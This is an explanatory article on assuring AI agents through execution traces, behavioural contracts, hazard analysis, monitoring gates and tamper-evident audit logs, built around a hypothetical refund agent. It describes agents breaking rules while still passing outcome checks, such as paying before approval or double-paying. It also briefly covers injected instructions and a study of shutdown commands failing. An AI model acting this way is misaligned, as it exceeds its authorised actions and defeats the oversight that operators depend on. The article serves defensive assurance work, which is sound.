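# Assuring AI agents with execution traces, behavioural contracts, testing and governance review

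## What it means to assure an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that read or change other systems. It may query a database, run a command, send a message or move money, and it receives the result of each step before choosing the next. A wrong step can do damage that a wrong chat reply cannot. *ContractBench* (2026), which introduces a test suite for such agents, mentions broken workflows, corrupted databases and irreversible side effects.

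Assuring an agent means giving someone who must rely on it justified confidence in a stated claim about its behaviour. "The agent is safe" is too vague a claim, because nobody can collect evidence for it before deciding which actions would count as unsafe. The amount of evidence needed depends on who is relying on the claim and for what. A finance manager who lets an agent pay customers unsupervised needs more evidence than a developer who reads every payment before it goes out. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers, testers of agents have to ask what evidence justifies trust in the whole system, over realistic runs and operating conditions, rather than whether a component returned the correct output, as they used to.

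### Tool calls, deployments, traces and contracts

A language model by itself only produces text. A program around it sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far, reads the reply, and runs a tool if the reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its arguments (for instance a refund tool, an order number and an amount). The program returns the tool's result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the run ends. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) defines an agentic system as a program that calls one or more language models while it runs and acts on their replies. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, attributes an agent's behaviour to the interaction of the model, control logic, stored state and tool interfaces. Testing the model alone would therefore miss most of an agent's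 behaviour.

A claim about an agent is therefore a claim about a deployment, meaning the exact combination of model, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment. If a company updates the model or rewords a line of its policy, the result is strictly speaking a new deployment, and the old evidence may no longer apply. Ge and colleagues point out that changes to prompts, models or interfaces can affect behaviour that developers had already accepted.

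A trace is the ordered record of one run: the messages, tool calls, results, approvals and delegations to other agents, and how the run ended. One deployment can produce different traces from the same request, because the model's output is partly random and the outside systems change. *A Trace-Based, Memory-Constrained Theory of Agentic AI* (Koohestani et al., 2025) therefore treats an agent and its environment together as a probability distribution over finite traces.

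A contract is a requirement on the agent's behaviour, written so that anyone with the trace can judge whether the agent kept it. Let C(τ) be 1 if trace τ satisfies contract C, and 0 if it breaks it. A claim about a deployment then often takes the form

Pr( C(τ) = 0 ) ≤ ε

where the probability runs over the traces that the deployment produces under stated conditions, and ε is the failure rate that the person relying on the claim can accept. A single bad trace refutes the claim that the agent never breaks C. Good traces, however many, do not prove that claim; they only lower the ε that the evidence supports.

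### The refund agent

In a hypothetical example, an online shop gives an agent three tools: lookup_order reads an order, check_policy determines whether a refund is allowed and records any approval, and issue_refund pays the refund. The shop sets three rules.

- R1: no refund before approval is on record.
- R2: no refund above 100 dollars.
- R3: a confirmation to the customer follows every refund before the session ends.

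One run leaves this trace:

1. A customer asks for a refund on order 1187.
2. The agent calls lookup_order, which returns 42 dollars paid.
3. The agent calls issue_refund, which pays 42 dollars.
4. The agent calls check_policy, which approves the refund.
5. The customer receives a confirmation.

The final state is right, since the customer has the 42 dollars, an approval is on file and the confirmation has gone out. The run therefore passes an outcome check, a test that looks only at the final state or answer. R2 holds because 42 is less than 100, and R3 holds because step 5 comes after step 3. But the agent broke R1 at step 3, when it paid out money that no one had yet approved. A corrupt success is a run like this one, which passes its outcome check although the agent broke a rule on the way.

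The approval for order 1187 did arrive, and nobody lost anything, but the same fault could lose money on another order. Suppose the shop is choosing between two agents, one that always checks before paying and one that always pays before checking. On orders that qualify for a refund, both end in the same state, so a test suite of a hundred legitimate refunds gives both a perfect score. The results differ on the first order that the policy rejects, because by then the second agent has already sent the money. An outcome check can catch the fault there, but only if someone included such an order in the suite. Checking R1 against the trace catches it on any order, including those where it does no harm.

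*AgentTrustCI* (2026) describes a tool for running such checks as ordinary software tests. It includes a similar example, in which the evidence behind the agent's answer looks sufficient but the agent did not follow the required path. The example comes from a set of 55 cases written for the purpose, so it does not show how common the fault is. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) checked 424 recorded traces from simulated customer service and found violations that outcome-only scoring had not captured.

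### How assurance differs from benchmarking, observability and monitoring

Benchmarking runs agents on a fixed set of tasks and reports a score, usually to compare models. The score applies to the benchmark's own tasks, tools and grading rules, which differ from those in the shop's deployment. Grading also tends to check only the end state. In the benchmarks that *ContractBench* criticises, an agent may paraphrase or even lose a tool's output without penalty, so long as the workflow finishes correctly. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites work which found that seemingly small choices in benchmark design can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. A benchmark result can still be evidence in an assurance argument if someone can show that the benchmark resembles the deployment in the respects that matter to the claim.

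Observability is the ability to work out from recorded data what happened inside a system. Ge and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Users of its research agent complained that it missed information that was easy to find, and the developers could not tell whether the cause was poor search queries, a bad choice of sources or failing tools. They added tracing to the live system and could then locate the failures. Tracing helps with diagnosis, but it does not define what counts as a fault. Even if the shop recorded all five steps of the refund run in full, it would have no reason to regard step 3 as a fault until someone had written down R1.

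Monitoring applies a standard by comparing a live system with chosen signals or rules, and it raises an alarm when they disagree. A monitor for R1 would flag order 1187. The finance manager could not learn from it whether R1, R2 and R3 are the right rules, whether the agent has another way of paying that is not monitored, or how the agent would act in a situation that has not yet come up. Someone has to argue those points separately, partly from tests and partly from the design of the system.

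Koch and Wellbrock define assurance more narrowly. In their scheme, evaluation establishes what happened, governance decides what should happen, and orchestration (the control of a run while it is under way) decides what may happen now. They reserve "assurance" for evidence that lets someone later prove that the controls worked. The definition above is wider because the finance manager also needs to know that the rules were worth enforcing and that the evidence covers her own deployment.

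### What the field borrows, and how well it fits

Most methods for assuring agents come from four older traditions in software and safety engineering. In design by contract, a programmer writes down what each piece of code needs from its surroundings (the assumption) and what the code must then do (the guarantee). *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) applies this idea to agents, arguing that existing output filters do not specify preconditions or monitor invariants, the conditions that must hold throughout a run. Runtime verification checks individual executions of a program against a formal rule, which is far easier than proving that every possible execution satisfies the rule. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work that applied runtime verification to agents. In fault injection, engineers deliberately break one part of a system to see how the rest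 responds. The workbench in *AgentCheck* (2026) does this to agents by intercepting their tool calls and altering what the calls return. The fourth tradition is the audited safety case, in which the developers of a hazardous system write out the argument linking their claim to their evidence, and an outsider examines the argument and the evidence. Such a document is more generally called an assurance case.

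These traditions developed around software that behaves more predictably than a language model. Mirto and colleagues list five assumptions of classical testing that fit agents poorly, and all five are a problem for the refund agent.

| Classical assumption | What happens with the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The same test gives the same result | The agent may check first in one run and pay first in the next, on an identical request |
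| Evidence about components supports claims about the system | All three tools worked correctly on order 1187; the fault lay in the order of the calls |
| Engineers can state requirements exactly | R2 is exact, but a rule such as "escalate difficult cases appropriately" is not |
| Test conditions can stand in for real ones | Customers write whatever they like, and outside services fail or change |
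| Engineers settle correctness before release | Later changes to the policy, the model or the agent's stored memory can shift its behaviour |

Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that the left-hand column simplifies testing, and they regard the classical methods as still necessary. Agents also undermine some tests more than others. A test that requires the agent's reply to match an expected text word for word will fail constantly when the wording varies from run to run. R1 does not depend on the wording, or on how many times the agent looks up the order before it acts, so it applies equally to a hundred different traces. This is the main reason contracts transfer to agents better than exact-output tests do. Contracts do not help with the third row of the table, because someone must still turn "appropriately" into a condition that can be checked in a trace.

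Research effort is uneven too. Of the 262 papers in the review, 105 are mainly about evaluating behaviour, and only 14 are about whether evidence stays valid over time. A single reviewer screened the papers, and the counts measure the volume of work, not its quality. Ge and colleagues find a similar imbalance in their collection, where testing has the largest share of contributions and requirements the smallest, and where evidence from sustained real operation is limited. Developers can choose among many ways of testing an agent but have much less research to help them decide what the tests should establish.

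### A framework in four layers

*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) combines contracts, runtime checking and fault injection in one design. The paper came out in March 2026 and appears in the proceedings of ENASE, a software engineering conference held in Benidorm that May. The design is meant for systems in which several agents work together; a single refund agent is the simplest case.

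The paper's first layer records each run as a Message-Action Trace. The record of each step includes the agent that acted and its role, the action, the result, links to supporting evidence, the contracts that applied and the verdict on each. A step contract covers a single record. R2 can be a step contract because the refund call contains the amount. A trace contract covers the run so far or the whole run. R1 and R3 must be trace contracts, because checking R1 requires the earlier steps and checking R3 requires the end of the session. A run fails if it breaks any trace contract, and the record identifies the first step at which a violation occurred. One of the paper's contract templates is close to R1. It requires a verification step within a set number of steps before any call with outside effects.

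The second layer is stress testing, which the framework treats as a search. The tester may reword the request, delay a tool or reorder retrieved documents. Each change carries a penalty, and the search looks for the combination with the lowest penalty that makes the system break a contract. In the third layer, the tester injects everyday faults, such as timeouts, stale data and garbled replies, where the agents interact with outside services, retrieved documents and shared memory. The system passes if it achieves containment, meaning that it detects and handles the fault within a set number of steps and the final result still meets the contracts.

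The fourth layer is a gate, a component that checks a proposed tool call before it runs. It restricts each agent to a list of permitted tools and parameter ranges, and it can allow a call, change it, block it or escalate it to a human for approval. A gate that enforced R1 would have stopped the payment at step 3. Paduraru and colleagues count the gate as part of the system under test, and the other three layers as the test equipment around it. Any claim about the deployment must therefore cover the gate's mistakes, including legitimate refunds that it wrongly blocked.

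The framework also separates task failure from contract failure. Order 1187 is a task success but a contract failure. An agent that refused every refund would comply with R1, R2 and R3 but be useless to the shop, so the two failure rates need to be read together.

The paper contributes definitions, metrics and a protocol but reports no experiments, leaving a prototype and a systematic empirical study to later work. That study does not appear to have been published yet. The project that funded the framework also lists a companion paper from the same conference, *Trace-to-Logic Assurance for Agentic AI* (Paduraru, Macovei and Stefanescu, 2026), but judging by its subtitle, it is about mining probabilistic rules from traces rather than the promised comparison of systems and governance settings. Koch and Wellbrock rate the group of papers to which the framework belongs "high" on runtime control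 and on assurance, but those ratings record which topics the papers address, not whether the methods work. For now, the four layers are a useful way to divide the work, but other experiments will have to show whether any of them catches real faults in real agents.

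## Deciding what has to be shown

The shop must first decide what the evidence about its refund agent has to show. It defines the boundary of the deployment, lists the harms that could follow, and derives requirements from them. It then gives each requirement an owner and an acceptance criterion, which is the test result the owner will accept.

The boundary includes every part of the deployment except its environment. Customers, the order database and the payment provider lie outside it, so whatever the shop says about them is an assumption. If the shop later lets the agent send vouchers, the boundary changes and the shop needs to review the list of harms again. It is easy to draw the boundary too tightly. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (SEI, 2026) criticises security teams that test generative AI systems by attacking them. It says the teams concentrate on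 the model instead of the system around it and do not connect their findings to real-world harm.

### From harms to requirements

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works through these steps for a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. All three tools work as designed, but when the agent moves the meeting, it emails the user's colleagues and discloses what the appointment is for.

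To find such problems in advance, the developers list everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it, such as the other attendees. They write down what each person values and what losing it would mean. For example, a user could lose privacy, and an attendee could miss timely news of a change. Next they ask which agent behaviours could cause each loss, and which losses are serious enough to prevent. This gives them two requirements: emails may contain only essential event details unless the user authorises more, and every change must promptly reach all attendees.

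Doshi and colleagues then turned the requirements into rules about data and tool calls, and used a program to search every possible run, up to a fixed length, of a simplified model of the agent. The search quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added. This result applies only to the simplified model, and they left the component that would enforce the rules on a real agent to future work.

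### Two methods for finding hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and the effects of each failure, then score the failures for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. One failure mode of lookup_order is a timeout, which leaves the agent without the amount the customer paid. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the method to AI systems by matching each failure with its causes, observable signals and controls. The failures it covers include changed tool interfaces, unclear escalation paths and staff who trust automated output too readily.

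Detection deserves a pessimistic score when the system is an agent. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, classed about 75% of the failures it observed as silent. In these cases, the run finished without an error message, and only someone who read the output could see that it was unusable.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) used FMEA to sort the findings of monitors on an auditing agent. Over 220 runs on synthetic documents, fixed rules sent 243 findings of critical severity to people and 10,210 of marginal severity to automatic tracking. But the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. Severity scores therefore help a team prioritise only the failures it can detect.

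FMEA is also a poor fit for order 1187, where no part failed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits that case better because it covers control and interaction between parts. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the method, which has four steps. Analysts define the losses and the hazards that lead to them, model who controls what and with what feedback, identify the unsafe control actions, and look for scenarios that explain why each could happen.

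For the refund agent, the losses are money the shop pays but does not owe and money a customer is owed but never receives. The finance manager controls the agent through the policy and its permissions. The agent controls payments through issue_refund and gets its feedback from what the tools return. In STPA, the analyst asks four questions about that control action.

| Question about issue_refund | Unsafe case | Requirement |
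|---|---|---|
| What if the agent does not call it? | The policy approves a refund, but the session ends without payment | R4 (new): the agent pays every approved refund or hands it to a person before the session ends |
| What if the agent calls it when it should not? | The approval covers 42 dollars and the agent pays 90; or the agent pays the same refund twice | R1, tightened: the approval must match the order and the amount. R5 (new): total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid |
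| What if the call comes too early or too late? | The agent pays before approval, as on order 1187 | R1 |
| What if it stops too soon or lasts too long? | Does not apply, because a payment has no duration | None |

The exercise can find failures that R1, R2 and R3 allow, such as the double payment. Suppose the payment provider transfers 42 dollars but its reply gets lost. The agent assumes the payment failed and pays again. An approval is on record, each payment is below 100 dollars and the customer gets a confirmation, so all three rules hold even though the shop has paid twice. The payment tool could also prevent this by recognising a repeated request and ignoring it, which would not require changing the agent.

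The finance manager would own R1, R2 and R5, because any loss comes out of her budget, and she might require that no test run violate them. The head of customer service would own R3 and R4. He might accept one miss in a hundred, because his staff can correct a missed confirmation or a late refund the next day. R4 also rules out an agent that refuses everyone.

Few published studies have tried STPA on language-model agents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to a coding agent inside an AI company. The analysts list ways the engineer's shutdown command could go wrong: the engineer might fail to give it when the model stops responding, give it during normal operation, or give it too late. They reconstructed the company from public documents, so the study shows which questions STPA raises but cannot show whether answering them prevents accidents.

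Teams can also have a language model draft the analysis, but the analysis then depends on the model. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, reports that models estimate the three FMEA scores inconsistently and that people must check them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats a model-based STPA tool as a safety-relevant system. The tool's developers ran STPA on it and derived 29 principles, each linked to the code that enforces it.

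### Failures that others have already seen

A hazard analysis depends on what the people doing it can imagine, and lists of known failures can help them think of more hazards. Paduraru and colleagues condense earlier findings into five classes of failure and give each a condition that a monitor can check for in a trace.

For lack of progress, they count the remaining work at each step with a number Φ, for example the unresolved subtasks plus pending approvals plus active retries. A run has stalled if it has not ended and

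Φ(sₜ₊₁) ≥ Φ(sₜ) for every step t in a window of set length,

where sₜ is the state of the system at step t. The window needs care, since an agent that keeps checking for a slow manager's approval would look stalled if the window were short.

The second class is the spread of unsupported claims, in which later steps build on an error the system accepted early on. A checker splits the final response into single claims, looks in the trace for evidence for each, and computes the share that lack support but that later steps still used. A true claim without a source counts against the agent, because the checker tests for evidence rather than truth. The checker also misses any false assumption that the agent acted on but never mentioned to the customer, because it takes claims only from the final response.

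Role drift occurs when an agent takes an action that its assigned role does not allow, and its drift score is the share of its steps in which this happens. The score for order 1187 is zero because the refund agent may use all three tools, so it misses the early payment, which only R1 detects.

The two remaining classes concern security. Injected instructions are text from an untrusted source, such as a customer's email, that causes the agent to take an unsafe action. Misuse occurs when the agent completes a harmful task, or takes a harmful action on an outside system, without refusing, containing the harm or escalating. A monitor can detect either one only if somebody has listed the unsafe actions and harmful end states.

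Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, started instead from recorded runs. They identified 14 failure modes in 150 traces and grouped them into three categories: flaws in system design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify or end a task. Their full dataset has more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven popular frameworks. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So people can apply the definitions consistently, at least on a small sample. This doesn't show that the list is complete, and Cemri and colleagues don't claim that it is.

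Lack of progress, unsupported claims and role drift have counterparts among the 14 modes, but injected instructions and misuse are not central to that taxonomy. The two schemes also define failure differently. Cemri and colleagues count a run as failed when it misses its task objective, so order 1187 would not qualify. A shop that used only their list would therefore overlook its corrupt successes.

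A later study, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), gives some idea of how many traces such a list needs. It sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific labels. Random samples of 50 runs recovered all the broad and narrower categories but only about 81% of the specific labels, and samples of 2,000 still missed some. One of the rarest labels was for an agent misreading a tool's output, which could lead the refund agent to pay the wrong amount.

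*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) argues for deriving the list from each system's traces, because no general list reflects that system's tools, roles or domain. A new deployment has no traces yet, so the shop would have to start with STPA and a general list, then revise both after test runs. To work out who should fix a failure, the shop can record where in the workflow it happened and whether the agent, the surrounding system or their interaction caused it, as *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) does.

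### A contract that covers missing evidence

Requirements usually describe what an agent should do when it has all the information it needs. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a contract format that also covers cases where information is missing. Each contract deals with one consequential decision and specifies its trigger, the evidence required, the limits of the agent's authority, one accountable owner and the acceptance criteria. Rules keep their identifiers permanently, so a reference to R3 in an old trace still points to the right rule. The contract omits tool names and test scripts so that engineers can change them without revising the contract.

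Five entries describe behaviour. A version for the refund agent could read:

- Must: obtain an approval that matches the order and the amount before paying.
- Must not: refund more in total than the customer paid.
- Clarify: if the customer has two recent orders and has not said which one is meant, ask.
- Abstain: if the order record is missing or out of date, pay nothing and explain why.
- Escalate: if the claim is above 100 dollars, pass the decision to the finance manager.

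If a shop recorded every case where the agent asked for clarification, abstained or escalated as "not resolved", it could not tell whether to improve its request form, its database or its staffing.

Song also separates missing evidence from a verified negative, which is a reliable finding that something is absent. Suppose an agent must use lookup_order to check for earlier refunds before paying one. The lookup can return a usable answer, search successfully and find nothing, fail, or return outdated data. If the database times out, the agent has learned nothing about earlier refunds, and it may pay twice if it treats the timeout as "no earlier refund". Under Song's rule, the agent may only abstain or escalate after the timeout, and it must name the missing item.

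A search that runs successfully but finds nothing is harder to judge. An empty result means there was no refund only if the database holds every refund the shop has paid, which it doesn't if refunds agreed by telephone are in a separate file. The contract has to list which sources are complete enough for an empty result to count, and someone has to inspect the real records before the owner approves the contract.

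Song's two case studies are illustrations, not controlled experiments. One is a small conventional program, with no language model, that divides electricity demand between two data centres. When the record for one site was missing, a version that replaced the gap with zero reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts without evidence. A version that followed the contract reported insufficient evidence and named the site. The other case, about approving product reviews, uses invented numbers to show how a better overall score can hide a leak of personal data. The cases make the rule easy to grasp, but they do not measure how often language-model agents confuse a failed lookup with a negative answer, or how much a contract reduces that error.

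### Requirements that nobody wrote down

This step fails mainly when the contract leaves something out. A checker with only R1, R2 and R3 would pass the double refund no matter how many tests were run. Song concedes that an agent can pass every test in the method and still fail in a way the contract doesn't cover.

Some omissions come from vague goals such as "act helpfully", which depend on context, as Mirto and colleagues note. Others arise when developers give a coding assistant an incomplete description of an agent. Song observes that the assistant fills each gap with its own default, and that nobody reviews these defaults until one fails.

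STPA finds some omissions before release, but only for control actions that appear in the analysts' model. If the model leaves out a second screen where shop staff can issue refunds, nobody will ask whether the agent can see those payments. Live runs can expose what the analysts missed. Song recommends comparing every run with the situations the contract anticipates, and having experts review groups of runs that resemble none of them. By then the agent may already have paid, so the shop still has to count unknown omissions in the residual when it weighs the evidence as a whole.

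Restricting what the agent can do reduces the problem. Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent with three tools because they thought the wide scope of a general-purpose agent made precise safety requirements hard to state. The refund agent is similarly narrow, and only one of its tools moves money. If the shop gave it a general tool for running commands, the analysts would have to ask the same four questions about every command it could run.

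## Recording what the agent did

A checker can apply R1 to R5 only if the trace contains the facts that the rules mention. The log line "refund issued, 42 dollars" would be enough for R2. For R1, the checker also needs the order number, the approval, and whether the approval came before the payment. The shop has to choose these fields before the agent goes live, because later analysis cannot recover details that no component recorded.

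### The fields of a record

The Message-Action Trace of Paduraru and colleagues has one record per step:

rₜ = ⟨t, iₜ, role(iₜ), ŝₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁, provₜ, Iₜ, verdictₜ⟩

Here t is the step number and iₜ is the agent that acted. The summary ŝₜ describes the state of the system before the action, using identifiers and redacted values instead of full contents. The action aₜ includes its arguments, and oₜ₊₁ is the result it returned. The provenance entry provₜ links items in the trace and labels each link, for example as "supports" or "derived from". Iₜ lists the step contracts that apply to this kind of action. The verdict gives the result of the checks, the identifiers of any broken contracts, the severity, and the response, such as a retry or an escalation.

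Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a trace format that records the call the model proposed separately from the call that ran, since the two differ whenever a gate changes an argument. The format also has fields for the policy version, the exact version of the agent's code, the person who approved the action and what that person saw on the screen. Without the version fields, nobody could tell which deployment produced a trace.

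A record for step 3 of the refund run, drawing on both formats, could look like this.

| Field | Record for step 3 |
|---|---|
| Run, step and time | Run 5081, step 3, 14:02:11 |
| Agent and role | Refund agent; handles refunds |
| Deployment | Versions of the model, prompt, refund policy and tool code |
| Authority | The customer's request in step 1, under the shop's refund policy |
| State before the call | Order 1187; 42 dollars paid; no approval on record |
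| Proposed call | issue_refund, order 1187, 42 dollars |
| Call that ran | The same |
| Result | Success, payment reference P-774 |
| Provenance | Amount derived from the lookup_order result in step 2 |
| Contracts checked | R1, R2, R5 |
| Verdict | R1 broken (severity: hard); R2 kept; R5 undecidable |
| Response | None |

R3 and R4 are absent because a checker can judge them only when the session ends. R5, the cap on total refunds, is undecidable here because lookup_order returned the $42 paid but no information about earlier refunds.

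The authority field matters more once agents delegate to each other. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels: the human user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tool. It calls for every consequential action to be traceable to a person and to what that person delegated. A valid password for the payment system does not establish this, since the agent could use it to issue a refund that nobody requested.

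Separate fields also make the log easier to search. Bindschaedler and his co-authors planted a failure in a synthetic log and looked for the relevant safety check. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the proper field returned only the correct one. They wrote both the failure and the queries, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

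Organisations do not need to invent their own trace format, because the open-source project OpenTelemetry defines common formats for data about running software. It represents a run as a set of spans. Each span covers one timed operation, such as a model call or a tool call, and carries named attributes. The project's conventions for generative AI standardise those names so that different products can read the same trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends these conventions to agents.

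The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that they remained in "Development" status and listed changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls and an event for evaluation results, which might carry a contract verdict. Version 1.41 requires the name of each tool-call span to include the tool's name, so a checker for R1 can easily distinguish issue_refund from check_policy.

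The changes can also break a checker. Version 1.37 renamed the attribute for the model's provider. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, existing software keeps producing the older format unless its developer opts in to the new one. A checker that looks for the new name would miss the provider in a trace that uses the older format. The shop should therefore record the version of the conventions with each trace.

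An agent's authority is harder to record. The attributes for the agent's identifier, name and version identify the software that ran. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* explains that these suit a developer tracing a fault to a particular build, but an auditor wants to know who authorised the agent and under what limits. The shop would have to add its own attributes for approvals, delegated authority and contract identifiers.

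### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

How complete does a record have to be? Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work backwards from the finding that an auditor must reach. They write it as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c its context, ν the verdict under a stated policy, r the responsible party or chain of parties, and σ the protection against later changes to the record. Each element corresponds to one dimension of auditability.

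| Dimension | Auditor's question | What to measure | Example of failure in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the necessary fields for each | The log lists every refund but no amounts |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases in the record, such as retries and approvals, and how much is missing | The log omits a blocked attempt to pay 90 dollars just before the 42-dollar payment |
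| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide | Nobody can decide R5 |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain back to the originator | The log names the tool but not the agent that called it |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, signed | An employee can edit the log unnoticed |

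Lifecycle coverage needs two measures because a record that includes nine out of ten phases may lack one step or a thousand. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these measures can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that happened but wasn't recorded. Marking the start and end of every approval request in the refund agent's log could resolve this.

Their central formal result concerns policy checkability. Let F be the set of fields that a rule needs. If some field in F is missing from every record that could bear on the rule, the verdict is ⊥, meaning undecidable, however many events the log contains. The proof is short because they define a rule as decidable only when the records together contain all of F. The shop's records lack a field for earlier refunds, so R5 is undecidable for every order, and logging more calls of the same kind would not help.

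The definition is a little too strict. If the agent paid 90 dollars on a 42-dollar order, it would break R5 whatever had happened earlier, and the trace would prove it. Because the field is missing, nobody can confirm that the agent kept R5, but the trace can still reveal some violations. The result also covers only rules that a machine can check, which excludes "escalate difficult cases appropriately".

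Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects as evidence that poor records are common. The scan produced 617 security findings, about 64% of which concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They acknowledge that these security flaws are only a proxy for poor auditability. A project with a vulnerable tool could still have an excellent log. The count is also uncertain. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and when a later version of the scanner examined another system, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

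Aegis is a gate that checks an agent's tool calls against its policies and, on the same path, writes a signed record of each tool's name, arguments and output. It records the immediate caller but not the full chain of delegation. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was less than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply, so a customer would not notice the difference.

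Nian and colleagues also study what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Their method uses secret keys to slightly bias each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed about 82 to 87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly. When the experimenters removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21.5 to 24.5%, against at most 4.2% for other methods. That is too low to assign blame on its own. The method also works only on text, and only if someone set up the keys in advance. It might identify the agent that wrote the confirmation to the customer, but it could not establish whether the approval came before the payment.

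The scanner, Aegis and the recovery method all come from the same research group. Nobody has yet measured all five dimensions on one deployed system. The argument about missing fields doesn't depend on those experiments, and the shop can apply it by listing the fields each of its rules needs.

### Making changes to the log detectable

Suppose an employee wants to hide the violation on order 1187, so he swaps the records of steps 3 and 4 to make the approval seem to come first. Nobody would notice the swap in an ordinary database, but a hash chain makes it detectable.

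A hash function H turns a record of any length into a short code. The same record always gives the same code, and nobody can feasibly find a different record with that code. Let r₂, r₃ and r₄ be the records of steps 2 to 4, and let ‖ mean joining two pieces of data end to end.

1. After the order lookup, the recorder stores r₂ and computes h₂ = H(r₂).
2. After the payment, it stores r₃ together with h₂, and computes h₃ = H(r₃ ‖ h₂).
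3. After the approval, it stores r₄ together with h₃, and computes h₄ = H(r₄ ‖ h₃).

If the employee swaps r₃ and r₄, the approval record follows r₂ but still carries h₃ as the code of its predecessor. A verifier recomputes h₂ from r₂, sees that it differs from h₃, and knows that someone has altered the log.

The employee can respond by recomputing every code after the swap, which makes the chain consistent again. Only someone who kept a copy of the original h₄ can then expose him. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) acknowledges this limit in a similar recorder for personal computers. A user with full administrator access can stop the recorder, alter the stored records and rebuild the whole structure.

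The end of the chain is also weak, because no later record contains the last one's hash. In a test on 10,000 events, Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted records at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the changes and missed the one to the final record. They closed this gap by sealing records in batches. The recorder combines a batch's hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any record in the batch changes the root. An auditor needs only seven other hashes to confirm that a record belongs to a batch of 100.

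Digital signatures make rebuilding harder. The recorder signs each root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An employee without the private key cannot produce a valid replacement. But the shop itself holds the key, so the signature does little to help a customer in a dispute with the shop. Signing old logs also helps little because, as Nian and colleagues note, a late signature protects a record only from the time of signing, and someone may have changed it before then.

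Outside anchoring protects against a dishonest operator. The recorder regularly deposits the latest root with a party the operator does not control, such as a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. The operator can then no longer rewrite events from before the last deposit without creating a mismatch with the deposited root. Anchoring also exposes forks, in which the operator shows different people two versions of the history, each internally consistent. In the same series of tests, anchoring detected every fork, while hash chains and batch roots detected none.

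Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that making one deposit every 100 events on a low-cost blockchain network would cost 2.30 dollars per 100,000 events, at assumed prices. They say that write-once storage with a hash chain is enough for internal audit, which would cover the finance manager's needs. A blockchain is worthwhile when the parties to a possible dispute have not agreed beforehand on someone they both trust.

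### Whether the log is complete and true

An intact hash chain proves that nobody changed the records after the recorder sealed them. The chain can still be intact if a payment bypassed the recorder or a record was false when it was sealed. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) sets out conditions under which a log would be complete. Only one component may hold the credentials for changing outside systems. Before it makes a change, it must send a record to the recorder and wait for a sealed acknowledgement, and the recorder's signing key must be secure. Every change within the declared boundary then has a record. For the refund agent, only the code behind issue_refund would hold the payment provider's key, and it would not issue a refund until the recorder had confirmed. The drawback is that no customer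 could get a refund while the recorder was down.

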